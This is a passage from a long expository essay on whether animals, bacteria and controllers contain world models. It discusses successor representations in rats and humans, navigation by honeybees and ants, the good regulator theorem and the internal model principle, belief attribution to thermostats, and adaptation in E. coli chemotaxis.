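Russek and colleagues simulated larger mazes modelled on Tolman's and found the same pattern. In the older experiments on latent learning and outcome devaluation, the reward changed but the connections between states did not. Tolman and Honzik's rats, and those of Adams and Dickinson, could therefore have succeeded with a successor representation. To show that an animal has a full model, an experimenter has to change the connections.

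### When the connections change

Tolman's best-known attempt to do this was the sunburst maze of 1946. He and two colleagues trained 56 rats to reach food by a roundabout path, then blocked it and offered 18 new paths that fanned out from the same platform. Of the 53 rats the team counted, 19 took the path that led almost directly to the old feeding place, and 9 took the next most popular path. Ormrod notes that if rats carry a trained response over to whatever looks most similar, they should have chosen the paths beside the blocked one.

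Tolman used this result in 1948 to argue that rats acquire a "cognitive map", which psychologists usually take to mean an inner representation of space. In *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, the philosopher Delmore (2025) argues that this interpretation reads later psychology into Tolman's work.

Tolman's result has replicated poorly. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) collects 13 published studies, including the original, with 47 experiments on rats, monkeys and humans. The subjects took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17% of the experiments. In 32% they favoured paths next to the one they had been trained on, as the switchboard theory predicts. Tolman's rats could also have been heading for a lamp behind the food, although later studies seldom found that subjects did so.

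These failures remove what many textbooks present as the classic proof that rats have maps, but they don't show that rats lack them. A rat might know exactly where the food was and still have no reason to think that an unfamiliar path goes there. The evidence from devaluation and latent learning doesn't address this point either. Russek and colleagues cite "at least some evidence" from the early literature that animals can handle detours, which is a rather modest basis for crediting rats with a full model.

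The evidence in people is more direct. In 2017 Ida Momennejad and colleagues published two experiments designed to separate the three methods. In the first, 58 people watched two sequences of three images, each ending in a different reward. The experimenters then swapped either the rewards or the connections between the second and third images, and showed participants only the later images of each sequence. Finally, participants rated their preference between the two starting images. According to *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, psychologists had traditionally taken success after either kind of change as a sign of model-based learning.

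People changed their preference more after a swap of rewards than after a swap of connections. Stored values alone predict no change in either case, and a full model predicts an equal change in both, so the difference suggests a successor representation. But a successor representation alone cannot explain why people changed their preference much more after a swap of connections than when nothing had changed. They also took longer to answer after a swap of connections, as expected if some of them were working through the connections. A mixture of the successor representation and a full model fitted the data best.

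The second experiment tested whether people have a full model but learn about rewards faster than about connections. People steered a figure through the rooms of a castle. In one condition, the experimenters left the connections alone but added a large reward that made a different choice best in the middle of the route. A full model should handle this as easily as any other new reward, but the successor representation should not, because its stored visits from the starting point reflect the old choice. People did about as badly as after a change of connections, and worse than after a simple change of reward. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (2026) uses the same kinds of change, and its simulations include a full-model learner with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for connections.

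### Do honeybees have a map?

Biologists have had a similar argument about honeybees since the 1980s, again with shortcuts as the main evidence. In 1986 James Gould caught bees on their way to a familiar feeder, released them somewhere else, and reported that they flew straight towards the feeder. Most later attempts to reproduce this failed. In 1991 Fred Dyer found that bees took the shortcut only from places where they could see landmarks they knew from their usual route.

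Menzel (2023), in *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees*, still argues for something like a map. He draws on radar tracking of individual bees and on the waggle dance, which a returning bee uses to indicate the direction and distance of food. In his model, a bee stores aerial pictures of the landscape, each tied to compass directions, and these pictures form a network of places. He also thinks a bee following a dance recalls the landscape it should expect on the way. If so, it combines the dancer's directions with its own memory of the landscape.

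The rival view needs only path integration, which *Animal navigation without mental representation* describes as keeping track of a starting point by monitoring the distance and direction travelled. The result is a vector, an arrow with a length and a direction. An insect that stores one vector for each feeding place can find a shortcut between two of them by subtraction. If feeder A is 30 metres north of the nest and feeder B is 40 metres east, then in metres east and north the way from A to B is

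$$(40, 0) - (0, 30) = (40, -30)$$

which is 50 metres in a straight line, roughly to the south-east. The insect needs no information about the ground between them.

In *Vector-based navigation in desert ants*, the experimenters made ants walk in channels that hid every landmark, and the ants still took new, direct routes between feeding places they knew. Taking a new shortcut therefore does not prove that an animal has a map, although many researchers had treated it as the definitive sign of one. Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*, found that walking bumblebees can store several vectors in long-term memory and recall them at a familiar place to find their way home. They regard this as the basis for a "vector-based mental map", which makes the vector and map views look closer than they once did.

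The newest evidence favours vectors, at least for the beginning of a flight. In *Honeybees express foodward flight vectors after a detour* (2025), bees had to leave the hive through tunnels that took them off course. They turned to correct for the detour as soon as they emerged, although nothing in the landscape could have indicated which way to turn. Recruits new to the feeder did this as well as experienced foragers. But the experiment measured only the first turn, and the bees were reluctant to fly detours of more than about 60 degrees. A bee might still rely on a remembered landscape later in the flight, or when it is badly lost.

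A bee without a map can still do more than react. Subtracting vectors combines two separately learned facts in a new action, which nobody has shown in a single cell. A bee that can do this has information from which one could predict where a flight in any direction would end. By the definition used here, that is a world model, though a narrow one that covers only positions. If a high screen stood between two feeders, subtraction would still give the direct line, but a bee with a network of places could choose a way round before it set out. An experiment with screens might therefore separate the two views better than another search for shortcuts.

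### More kinds, or a continuum?

The successor representation seems at first to add another kind to the list. Russek and colleagues call the difference between model-free and model-based behaviour on these tests "categorical, and not a question of degree or learning speed". In their simulations, changing a method's settings never enabled it to pass a test it had failed. They also describe a variant that stores single-step connections and computes the expected visits just before each choice. It copes with a blocked path, but it assumes the animal will keep making its old choices later in the route, so it can fail when a new reward makes other choices better.

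But the formula for the successor representation allows for intermediate cases that those simulations did not include. Expected visits can reach more or less far ahead. Suppose that, in the maze with two boxes, a visit one step after the turn counts as *g* and a visit two steps after it as *g*², with *g* somewhere between 0 and 1. At *g* = 0 the rat predicts nothing beyond the present step, and the method reduces to ordinary stored values. At *g* = 1 it is the successor representation of the worked example. In between, a share *g*² of the value of turning left comes from the expected visit to X, and the rat has stored the rest as value belonging to the turn and the corridor. When the rat finds X empty, only the first share disappears, and the value of turning left drops from 10 to

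$$10(1 - g^2)$$

The value of turning left falls smoothly as *g* increases, but the rat turns right only once that value is below 2, which takes a *g* of about 0.89. This is a threshold in the physicist's sense, so in a series of animals with gradually increasing *g*, the choice would stay the same and then change suddenly.

Replay can similarly give an animal that relies on stored values some of the flexibility of one with a full model. An animal at rest might run through remembered steps and correct its stored values as if it were taking those steps again. If each run from the left turn to the empty box cuts the stored value by a tenth, 16 runs lower it from 10 to below 2. With enough replay the animal chooses as though it had planned, and with too little it acts out of habit. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* tested this idea on 24 people playing a thief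 who robs buildings, and found that signs of replay in their brains during rest predicted how well they later changed their plans.

The anatomy of the striatum also makes a gradual path plausible. Damage to its two parts has opposite effects, but Russek and colleagues point out that the parts belong to parallel circuits with similar wiring. Both also receive dopamine, the chemical thought to carry the error δ. They suggest that the same learning rule may operate in both parts, and that it would produce habits when its input is the present place and flexible choices when its input is the expected visits. A small change in the input to an old circuit could then have a large effect on behaviour.

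There is still a difference in kind at the bottom of the scale. An animal with *g* = 0 and no remembered steps to replay has only amounts of reward and no information about where its actions lead, whereas an animal with any higher *g* has some. But just above zero this information is too weak to change any choice in the maze, so an experimenter who records only which way the rat turns would miss it. Measuring how strongly the rat prefers each turn would be more sensitive, because emptying the box should slightly weaken the preference for going left even when the rat still goes that way.

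## Whether every good controller contains a model, from 1970

Experimenters who study rats try to infer from behaviour what is inside the animal. Around 1970 engineers began to ask, more generally, what any system must contain to keep something under control. If success required a model, experimenters could conclude that a rat has one from seeing it keep itself alive, without spoiling its food or rearranging its maze. But the same argument would apply to a bacterium, and perhaps to a thermostat.

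### The good regulator theorem

The best-known argument of this kind is in Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). In their setup, a system is in some state *s*, a regulator responds with an action *r*, and *s* and *r* together determine an outcome *z*. In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. The system includes the bird's flight, the regulator is the hunter's brain, and the outcome is a hit or a miss.

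They measured success by the entropy of the outcomes:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log p(z)$$

Entropy is low if the same outcome nearly always happens, and high if many outcomes are about equally likely. A regulator is optimal if no other regulator could make the entropy lower. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator's action is a function of the system's state, *r* = *h*(*s*), so it always does the same thing in the same state.

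To prove this, suppose that in some state the regulator tosses a coin between two actions with different outcomes. One of these outcomes is at least as common overall as the other. If the regulator always took the action that leads to the commoner one, the probabilities would become more unequal and the entropy would fall, so the coin-tossing regulator was not optimal. Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, gives an example with three equally likely states. In two of them the outcome is always A, and in the third a coin decides between A and B. A then happens five times in six, and the entropy is

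$$\tfrac{5}{6}\log_2\tfrac{6}{5} + \tfrac{1}{6}\log_2 6 \approx 0.65$$

Without the coin, the outcome is always A and the entropy is zero. An optimal regulator could still toss a coin to choose between two actions that lead to the same outcome. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator unnecessarily complex, and the word "simplest" in the theorem excludes it.

Conant and Ashby concluded from this small proof that a brain must model its environment if it regulates well enough to keep its owner alive. They wrote that this was no longer open to question.

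### Why the proof falls short of the title

A function of the system's state need not be a model of the system. If one action leads to the same outcome whatever the state, the simplest optimal regulator can take that action every time. The function is then constant, and Harwood points out that it would be strange to call this a model. The regulator could also pass the state on unchanged, as a mirror does. And the proof assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the system, which no hunter has, so the regulator never has to work anything out.

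Low entropy is also an odd measure of success. A thermostat that almost always kept a living room at 350°F (177°C) would score very well. Conant and Ashby knew of other measures, such as whether the outcome falls within a chosen set of good ones. They preferred entropy partly because it also works for outcomes that we can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawl.

Conant and Ashby were more careful about the word "model" than their title suggests. They started with a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral and moved by small changes to a relief model of Switzerland with exaggerated heights, then to a subway map that is accurate only about the connections. They found no natural boundary between models and everything else, so they chose one definition that seemed worth proving a theorem about. Someone who thinks the step to world models is gradual could cite this passage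 in support, although it is about the meaning of a word and not about brains.

### A repair that reaches inside the regulator

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, repairs the argument in two stages. In the first, the regulator sees only some data *X* that bear on the system's state *S*, and it maximises expected utility, the average value of the outcomes. The simplest optimal regulator then bases its actions only on *P*(*S* | *X*), the probabilities that a careful reasoner would give to the possible states after seeing the data. Harwood proves the same for entropy in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, but stresses that all these results show only that the regulator acts as if it had worked out the probabilities. A stored table of responses could produce the same actions.

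In the second stage, the data arrive in two rounds. The regulator sees *X*, stores some information *M*, and loses access to *X*. Then it receives further data *Y*, which determine what task it faces. Wentworth proves that *M* must be equivalent to *P*(*S* | *X*) if four conditions hold:

- The regulator's decisions are optimal.
- The data arrive at different times, so it has to store something.
- Storage is costly, so it stores as little as it can.
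- The tasks are varied enough that any two different sets of probabilities call for different actions in at least one task.

Suppose a rat explores three boxes and finds food in one and water in another. If it will only ever be hungry when it returns, it needs to store only which of the three boxes has the food. If it may be hungry or thirsty, it needs to store where both are, which is one of six possible arrangements. Because storage uses resources, it keeps nothing about the colour of the walls. If storage used none, the rat could keep every sight and smell from its visit and, once it got thirsty, work out from them where the water was.

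This gives a reason to expect models in animals with limited memories and varied, unpredictable needs. It doesn't suggest a threshold, because each new need may add only a little to what the animal has to store. The proof applies strictly only to optimal regulators, which animals are not. It also concerns information about the state of the world, such as where the water is. It doesn't show whether the rat has stored what its own movements would do, which is essential to a world model.

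### The internal model principle

In 1976, Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published a stricter theorem in control engineering. They showed that perfect control requires an internal model, a part of the controller whose dynamics reproduce those of the signals it must counteract.

Suppose that on a cold day a room needs 3 units of heating to stay at its target temperature. A simple controller supplies heating in proportion to the error *e*, the number of degrees by which the room is too cold. If it supplies 6 units per degree, the room settles half a degree below the target, because with no error there would be no heating. A better controller adds up the error over time and supplies heating equal to the total *x*:

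$$\frac{dx}{dt} = e$$

The total stops changing only when the error is zero, and by then it has reached 3. If the weather gets colder and the room needs 5 units, the total rises to 5 without anyone adjusting it. Engineers call this component an integrator.

The integrator contains a model in the sense that, when the error is zero, it obeys the same equation as a constant disturbance. The disturbance *w* obeys *dw*/*dt* = 0, and the integrator obeys *dx*/*dt* = 0. To counteract the daily rise and fall of the outdoor temperature perfectly, a controller would need an oscillator with a period of 24 hours. An integrator makes the error disappear for as long as the disturbance stays constant, although Conant and Ashby had thought that control by error could only be partial because the error has to happen first.

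Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, proves a version for systems with a finite number of states. He assumes that the whole system settles into a pattern set by the outside signal, that regulation is then perfect, that only errors drive the controller from outside, and that the controller's states over time are enough to distinguish every state of the signal. Let α_E move the signal on by one step, let α_C do the same for the controller, and let γ give the controller state that accompanies each signal state *w*. Then

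$$\alpha_C(\gamma(w)) = \gamma(\alpha_E(w))$$

and γ never gives two signal states the same controller state. So the controller runs through a faithful copy of the signal's steps. In a second version, regulation has to stay perfect when the system's parameters change, and it then follows that the controller uses error feedback as well as an internal model.

The original theorem was for linear systems. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, notes that no equally general result is available for nonlinear systems, which include most living things. Biologists have nonetheless applied the principle to bacteria. An internal model also contains much less than a world model. The integrator reproduces how the disturbance behaves when left alone, but it need not contain any information about how more heating would affect the room. Wonham himself says the principle captures only a "primitive"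 intelligence.

The theorem seems to draw a sharp line, since a controller either has an integrator or lacks one. But the integrator might leak:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = e - \frac{x}{\tau}$$

This equation also describes the leaky store in the simplest model of how *Stentor* gets used to taps. A room that needs 3 units of heating now settles 3/τ degrees below the target. As the leak gets slower, τ grows and the error shrinks smoothly towards zero, but only a store with no leak is a true integrator. The line is therefore at zero error, and a series of ever better controllers could approach it without any jump in what they do.

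### Beliefs that ignore the evidence

Psychologists and neuroscientists often use "internal model" differently, to mean a set of beliefs that a brain revises based on evidence. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) investigate how the two uses are related.

Baltieri and colleagues first separate the principle into four assumptions. The first is that the world divides into a controller, the thing it controls, and an environment that neither of them affects. The second is that this whole system eventually reaches its target states and stays there. The third is that the controller runs without input from then on, and the fourth is that each state of the environment corresponds to exactly one state of the whole system. They consider the third assumption strong, because a controller in a noisy world has to keep reacting to stay within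 its margin of error, and the fourth hard to justify. Without the fourth, the controller still models the whole system, including itself, but need not model the environment alone.

In their definition, a system *M* that runs by itself models another system *X* if a function μ assigns a state of *M* to each state of *X*, uses every state of *M*, and keeps in step as both systems change:

$$\mu(\text{next}(x)) = \text{next}(\mu(x))$$

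An ordinary clock models the 24 hours of the day in this sense. Its hour hand points at 3 at both three in the morning and three in the afternoon, and an hour later it points at 4 in both cases.

An observer can also read the function backwards. When the hand points at 3, the observer attributes to the clock the belief that it is 3 a.m. or 3 p.m. An hour later, the attributed belief is that it is 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. Baltieri and colleagues prove that every model of this kind counts as a form of Bayesian belief updating that uses sets of possibilities instead of probabilities.

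But it is a very limited form. The clock cannot detect whether it is dark, so no observation ever changes its belief. To make this consistent, Baltieri and colleagues attribute a coarse picture of the world to such a system. In the clock's picture, three in the morning could be followed by four in the morning or four in the afternoon, so knowing that it was dark at three would not help predict whether it is dark at four. Different beliefs also never overlap, whereas a person might think that it is between three and five, and later that it is between four and six. Control theory's internal models are therefore a special case of belief updating in which evidence has no effect.

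### Regulating and believing

Virgo and colleagues later proved a theorem that applies to every good regulator and doesn't need the assumptions behind the internal model principle. It builds on their earlier account of when an observer can consistently attribute beliefs to a system. A small thermostat example is enough to explain the theorem.

Suppose a room warms by one degree a minute when the heating is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. The thermostat has two inner states, "on" and "off", which turn the heating on and off. After each minute a sensor reports "cold" at 19 degrees or below, "warm" at 21 or above, and "middle" in between. "Cold" puts the thermostat in the "on" state, "warm" puts it in the "off" state, and "middle" leaves it as it was.

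An observer first chooses a good set, which contains every combination of thermostat state and temperature that counts as success. Suppose these are the six combinations with a temperature from 19 to 21 degrees.

Next, the observer looks for a regulating set, a non-empty set of good combinations that the system never leaves once it is in one of them. "On" at 21 degrees cannot belong to it, because the room would warm to 22. "Off" at 19 cannot belong either, because the room would cool to 18. The other four combinations form a cycle:

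$$(\text{on},19) \to (\text{on},20) \to (\text{off},21) \to (\text{off},20) \to (\text{on},19)$$

The belief map ψ then lists, for each state of the thermostat, the temperatures that accompany it in the regulating set:

$$\psi(\text{on}) = \{19, 20\}, \qquad \psi(\text{off}) = \{20, 21\}$$

When the heating is on, the observer interprets the thermostat as believing that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and when it is off, at 20 or 21. The interpretation is consistent only if these beliefs change as a careful reasoner's would, except that the thermostat may forget things.

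| Thermostat state | Belief | Sensor after a minute | What a reasoner would conclude | New state | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | 19 or 20 | middle | 20 | on | 19 or 20 |
| on | 19 or 20 | warm | 21 | off | 20 or 21 |
| off | 20 or 21 | middle | 20 | off | 20 or 21 |
| off | 20 or 21 | cold | 19 | on | 19 or 20 |

In each row the new belief includes the reasoner's conclusion, so the map is consistent. Every temperature the thermostat "believes" possible is also in the good range.

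Virgo and colleagues prove that this works for any deterministic regulator that changes in separate steps. If a system never leaves its regulating set, the belief map already pairs the next inner state with every situation that could come next, which is what consistency requires. They also prove the converse, that a consistent set of beliefs in which the goal is always met gives a regulating set. The proof also applies to an organism that regulates its own body temperature, and the beliefs are still about its surroundings.

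Unlike the clock, the thermostat has beliefs that depend on what it senses, and they overlap at 20 degrees. But to fill in the table, the observer had to know that the heating warms the room by one degree a minute, and the thermostat contains no such information. The same thermostat would also keep the temperature within the range in a better insulated room, where it changed by half a degree a minute. Under the theorem, the thermostat would then count as having a model of that room. An observer can interpret a regulator as having a model of any environment in which it would succeed, so the theorem does not show that the thermostat has a world model.

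### From the doorstop to the detective

Virgo and colleagues describe two extremes, a doorstop and a detective, that differ in their belief maps. The doorstop's map has a single entry, the whole regulating set, while the detective's successive states correspond to fewer and fewer suspects. Virgo and colleagues call the detective highly "intertwined" with the environment and place many systems of interest somewhere between the two.

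This range lets them explain why roboticists can build machines that do a job with no apparent model. Such machines have models too, but the models may be trivial. If trivial models count, though, it is no longer interesting to conclude that a bacterium or a brain has a model because it regulates something. The important question is how far the model is from trivial, and there is no agreed way to measure that.

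One could count the different beliefs each one has. The doorstop has one, the thermostat two and the detective a great many. The line between one belief and more than one is sharp, but the thermostat is on the same side as the detective.

The precision of a system's attributed beliefs is no better as a measure. Suppose a timer replaces the thermostat and switches the heating on for two minutes and off for two, starting when the room is at 19 degrees. Each of the timer's four states corresponds to exactly one temperature, so its attributed beliefs are more precise than the thermostat's, although it has no sensor. If someone opened a window and the room lost an extra degree, the thermostat would bring the temperature back into range, but with the timer it would swing between 18 and 20 degrees from then on. Virgo and colleagues require only that a regulator succeed from a suitable starting state,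 so both devices meet their condition. A good measure would have to account for how a system recovers from disturbances.

Ruffini proposes a measure based on the length of computer programs. If *K* is the length of the shortest program that describes something, the model content of a regulator *R* in a world *W* is

$$M(W{:}R) = K(W) + K(R) - K(W,R)$$

One can measure how much of a model a controller has by counting the bits saved by describing the controller and the system it controls together instead of separately. Having a model then becomes a matter of degree. Ruffini credits a simple on/off thermostat with a very compressed model, since its rule reflects that heating warms rooms. Under the internal model principle, the thermostat lacks the required kind of model, because the temperature keeps cycling around the target.

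No program can compute *K* in general, so Ruffini suggests recording the outcome with the regulator on and then off, and comparing how far a standard program can compress the two records. A much simpler record with the regulator on is supposed to be strong evidence that the regulator carries information about the world.

This test gives the wrong answer for a doorstop. A door in a gusty wind moves in a complicated way and a wedge holds it still, so the records with and without the wedge differ greatly. But a wedge takes so few bits to describe that it cannot share many with the wind. The probabilities in Ruffini's theorem are based on the record with the regulator on, and the most likely explanation of a still door is a day without wind. Someone who knows that the wind is blowing cannot use those probabilities to conclude that the wedge has a model of it. The measure itself gives the right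 answer here, and the error comes from the method of estimating it. For the detective, the measure itself is inadequate, because it compares the regulator's fixed program with the world's and so leaves out whatever the detective learns on the case.

Li and colleagues, who define world models for neural networks, rule out trivial ones with a set of conditions instead of a number. One condition is that changing the inner state should change the output to match. They cite a network that had learned to continue product reviews, in which one neuron tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. When researchers held that neuron at zero, the network wrote negative reviews. Another condition is that no equally simple function could read the model from the output. The small thermostat meets the first condition but fails the second, because its inner state and its output are the same thing. By Ruffini's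 measure, then, the thermostat has a little model content, but under Li and colleagues' conditions any model in it would be trivial.

### How much of the model belongs to the observer

Virgo and colleagues take their view of the observer's role partly from Dennett. The observer decides where the system ends and its environment begins, what the system is trying to do, and which regulating set explains how the system does it, and observers who decide differently will attribute different beliefs to the system.

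The facts still limit which beliefs the observer can find. If they decided that the thermostat's goal was to keep the room at 19 or 20 degrees, they would find no regulating set, because the temperature keeps reaching 21. The observer chooses the goal, but whether the thermostat achieves it depends on the thermostat and the room. Similarly, a passenger walking forward through a train may be moving at 5 kilometres an hour relative to the carriage and 105 relative to the platform, and both speeds are correct. Biologists who make the same choices for a bacterium and a rat can find real differences between the two.

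Virgo and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the observer's role. One could study every possible choice, score the choices numerically, or, for living things, take the good set to be all the states in which the organism still exists. The last idea suits a comparison of the bacterium with the rat, since both have to stay alive whatever an observer decides. But both do stay alive for a time, so both would have models according to the theorem, and distinguishing them would still require the missing measure of triviality.

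In the thermostat example, the observer supplied the facts about how heating affects the room, which are needed to predict the outcomes of actions. This is a more serious problem than the choice of goal. To find out whether a system has such information itself, one has to leave those facts out of the interpretation and try to recover them from the system. Richens and colleagues do this when they compute a model from an agent's policy alone.

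## What a bacterium computes when it follows a gradient, from 1972

Biologists know nearly every protein that *E. coli* uses to steer, and roughly how fast each one works. They can therefore check what information the cell stores and how the cell uses it, instead of inferring this from how well it steers.

### Runs, tumbles and a sudden change of water

In 1972 Howard Berg and Douglas Brown built a microscope that automatically followed a single swimming cell. The cell alternated between fairly straight swims, which they called runs, and abrupt changes of direction, which biologists now call tumbles. Lecuit (2021), in *Cellular Motility*, reproduces two of their tracks. A normal cell makes 26 runs in 29.5 seconds, at an average speed of 21.2 micrometres a second, while a mutant that cannot follow gradients swims for 7.2 seconds in a single run.

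Each tumble points the cell in a more or less random direction, so the cell doesn't turn towards food. Berg and Brown found that runs up a gradient of attractant lasted longer than other runs, and even a small difference is enough to move the cell towards the source. If runs up the gradient last 1.1 seconds and runs down it last 1 second, a cell swimming at 20 micrometres a second moves 22 micrometres towards the source and then 20 away, so each pair of runs brings it 2 micrometres closer.

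To lengthen the right runs, the cell has to detect that the concentration is rising. It might compare the concentrations at its front and back ends, or the present concentration with that of the recent past. Macnab and Koshland (1972) calculated in *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis* that the first method would be very difficult. In a shallow gradient to which bacteria respond strongly, the concentration differs by only one part in 10,000 between the ends of a 2-micrometre cell. At a low concentration, only about 60 molecules of attractant would be near each end at any moment, and that number would vary by about 13% by chance.

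Their experiment distinguished between the two methods. They pumped a stream of *Salmonella*, a close relative of *E. coli*, into a stream with a different concentration of the attractant serine, and the streams mixed within about 0.2 seconds. The concentration was then the same everywhere, so a cell could detect the large change only by comparing present with past, not by comparing its two ends.

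The cells responded to the change in concentration over time. When the serine rose from zero to 0.76 millimolar, they swam in smooth, straight lines as if they were climbing a gradient, although the water had none. Normal swimming took up to five minutes to return after some increases. When the serine fell from 1 to 0.24 millimolar, the cells tumbled constantly and recovered within 12 seconds. Mixing two streams with equal concentrations had no effect, so turbulence was not the cause. Cells kept at a steady concentration swam normally whether it was high or low, so the level itself was not the cause either. Macnab and Koshland concluded that bacteria have a rudimentary memory.

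Some bacteria do compare concentrations across their own length. *Individual bacterial cells can use spatial sensing of chemical gradients* reports this ability in single cells crawling over a surface. These cells move far more slowly than swimming bacteria, which gives them more time to average out the noise.

### From receptor to motor

*An Investigation of the Channel Capacity of Bacterial Chemotactic Sensors* (Cui and Marzen, 2026) describes the chain of reactions that links the chemical to the movement. Receptors in the cell's membrane form clusters with an enzyme called CheA. When a cluster is active, CheA passes phosphate groups to a small protein, CheY. CheY with phosphate attached binds to the motors that turn the cell's flagella, the long filaments that drive it forward, and makes the motors more likely to turn clockwise. When they do, the bundle of flagella comes apart and the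 cell tumbles. An attractant such as serine makes the cluster less active, so less CheY carries phosphate and the run continues.

This chain produces a response in 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. Segall (1985), in *Chemotaxis of Escherichia coli*, measured this by releasing chemicals from a fine pipette beside cells fixed in place by one flagellum.

On its own, the chain would make tumbling depend on the concentration of attractant, not on how it changes. A cell in rich water would hardly ever tumble, even when swimming away from the source. A slower process prevents this. The enzyme CheR attaches small chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors, and the enzyme CheB removes them. Methyl groups make a receptor cluster more active, while attractant makes it less active. When the attractant increases, activity drops at once, and then methyl groups build up and restore it.

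Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, measured this recovery in single cells and found it takes about ten seconds. The number of methyl groups therefore reflects the concentration over the last several seconds, while the attractant bound to the receptors reflects the concentration now. Because CheA's activity depends on both, it reflects how the current concentration differs from the recent one. Lyon (2015), in *The cognitive cell*, counts this as memory in the ordinary biological sense, though whether it makes a bacterium cognitive is controversial.

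### Returning exactly to rest

If an experimenter adds an attractant evenly throughout the water, the cells tumble less at first and then return to their original rate. According to *Complete characterization of robust perfect adaptation in biochemical reaction networks* (2023), that rate doesn't depend on the concentration of attractant. Biologists call this exact adaptation, and a simplified model shows how it can arise.

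Let *a* be the activity of the receptor clusters, *m* their methylation and *c* the concentration of attractant. Bacteria respond to ratios of concentrations, so the logarithm of *c* is what matters. In suitable units, and for small changes,

$$a = m - \ln c$$

Now suppose that methylation changes in proportion to the gap between the resting activity *a*₀ and the actual activity:

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = k\,(a_0 - a)$$

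At a constant concentration, methylation stops changing only when the right-hand side is zero, so that *a* = *a*₀. Neither the concentration nor the speed *k* affects the final activity. Suppose that half of the clusters are active at rest, and adding attractant reduces this to 20%. If the recovery time 1/*k* is ten seconds, the gap of 30 percentage points shrinks to 11 after ten seconds, to 4 after twenty and to 1.5 after thirty. If *k* were half as large, the recovery would take twice as long.

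The cell doesn't need a molecule that stores the resting activity and subtracts the actual activity from it. In 1997 Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler proposed that CheR adds methyl groups at a constant rate *R*, while CheB removes them only from active receptors, at a rate *Ba*. Then

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = R - Ba = B\left(\frac{R}{B} - a\right)$$

This is the same equation as before, with *R*/*B* as the resting activity and *B* as the speed. The resting activity is the level at which the two enzymes cancel each other out.

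Macnab and Koshland had suggested a different arrangement, in which the attractant speeds up one enzyme quickly and an opposing enzyme slowly. A cell that worked this way would also respond to a change and then recover, but it would return exactly to rest only if the two effects were equally strong at every concentration. A cell with slightly too much of one enzyme would settle at the wrong level. In 1999 Uri Alon and colleagues changed the amounts of the proteins in living cells. The resting rate of tumbling and the recovery time changed considerably, but the cells still returned to their new resting rate, as Barkai and Leibler's model predicts.

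Methylation therefore integrates the gap in activity. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, showed that Barkai and Leibler's model contains integral feedback, and argued that some form of it is necessary for adaptation to stay exact when protein amounts vary. *Internal Feedback in Biological Control* (2021) treats following a gradient as equivalent to adapting to steps in concentration, and so as requiring an integrator too. That requirement seems too strong for real cells. If a few methyl groups fell off by themselves, adaptation would be slightly inexact, but the cell would still tumble less while moving up the gradient.

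### What the integrator leaves out

By the internal model principle, the integrator is an internal model of a constant background. It doesn't cover a background that keeps rising. Suppose a cell swims steadily up a gradient, so that ln *c* grows at a constant rate *r*. The two equations then give

$$\frac{da}{dt} = k\,(a_0 - a) - r$$

and the activity settles at

$$a = a_0 - \frac{r}{k}$$

It stays below its resting level throughout the climb, and the gap is larger in a steeper gradient. Block (1983), in *Chemotactic Responses of Tethered Bacteria*, found this in cells fixed to a surface. When he made the concentration rise or fall exponentially, the share of time the motors spent turning counterclockwise shifted by a fixed amount that depended on the steepness.

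This deviation from the resting activity makes the cell run for longer while conditions improve. An engineer who wanted to hold the activity constant would call it an error and remove it by adding a second integrator, which would give the controller an internal model of steady rises. But the cell's response to a steady climb would then gradually fade, and it would go back to tumbling at its resting rate, which would make it worse at finding food.

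Cui and Marzen point out that, with exact adaptation, the activity returns to the same level after a long time at any constant attractant concentration, so it carries no information about that concentration. The methylation does, since it has to be higher at higher concentrations to bring the activity back to rest. In that sense the cell has a record of the background concentration, but it uses the record only to cancel the background's effect on the activity.

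### How little information the cell gets

Suppose the concentration rises exponentially, growing by a factor of about 2.7 with each centimetre. A cell that swims straight up this gradient at 20 micrometres a second for one second covers 20 of the centimetre's 10,000 micrometres. The concentration therefore rises by

$$e^{20/10000} - 1 \approx 0.002$$

or 0.2%, and by less if the cell swims at an angle. Real cells can respond to changes this small. Malaguti and ten Wolde (2021), in *Theory for the optimal detection of time-varying signals in cellular sensing systems*, cite experiments in which *E. coli* detected steady rises of only 0.1% a second.

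Mattingly and colleagues (2021) estimated how much information about these changes reaches CheA. They tracked swimming cells to measure the changes a cell encounters, then held other cells still and measured how strongly their CheA responded to small steps in concentration and how much its activity fluctuated when nothing changed. They estimated the information rate as 0.22 bits a second multiplied by the square of the gradient's steepness per millimetre. That is about 0.002 bits a second in a gradient one centimetre long and 0.035 in one of 2.5 millimetres, so the usual summary is "about 0.01".

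A cell would need one bit per run, or about one bit a second, to determine whether it was going up or down the gradient before each decision to tumble. Someone who guessed the direction once a second and was right 56% of the time would have about 0.01 bits a second. Mattingly and colleagues proved that a cell with only that much information could climb at up to 6% of its swimming speed. This maximum speed rises with the square root of the information rate, so doubling the speed takes four times the information.

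The cells climbed the gradient at about 66% of the maximum speed possible with the information they had. In the centimetre-long gradient they advanced only 0.43 micrometres a second on average, so they would need more than six hours to cover a centimetre, compared with about seven minutes for a cell that swam straight there.

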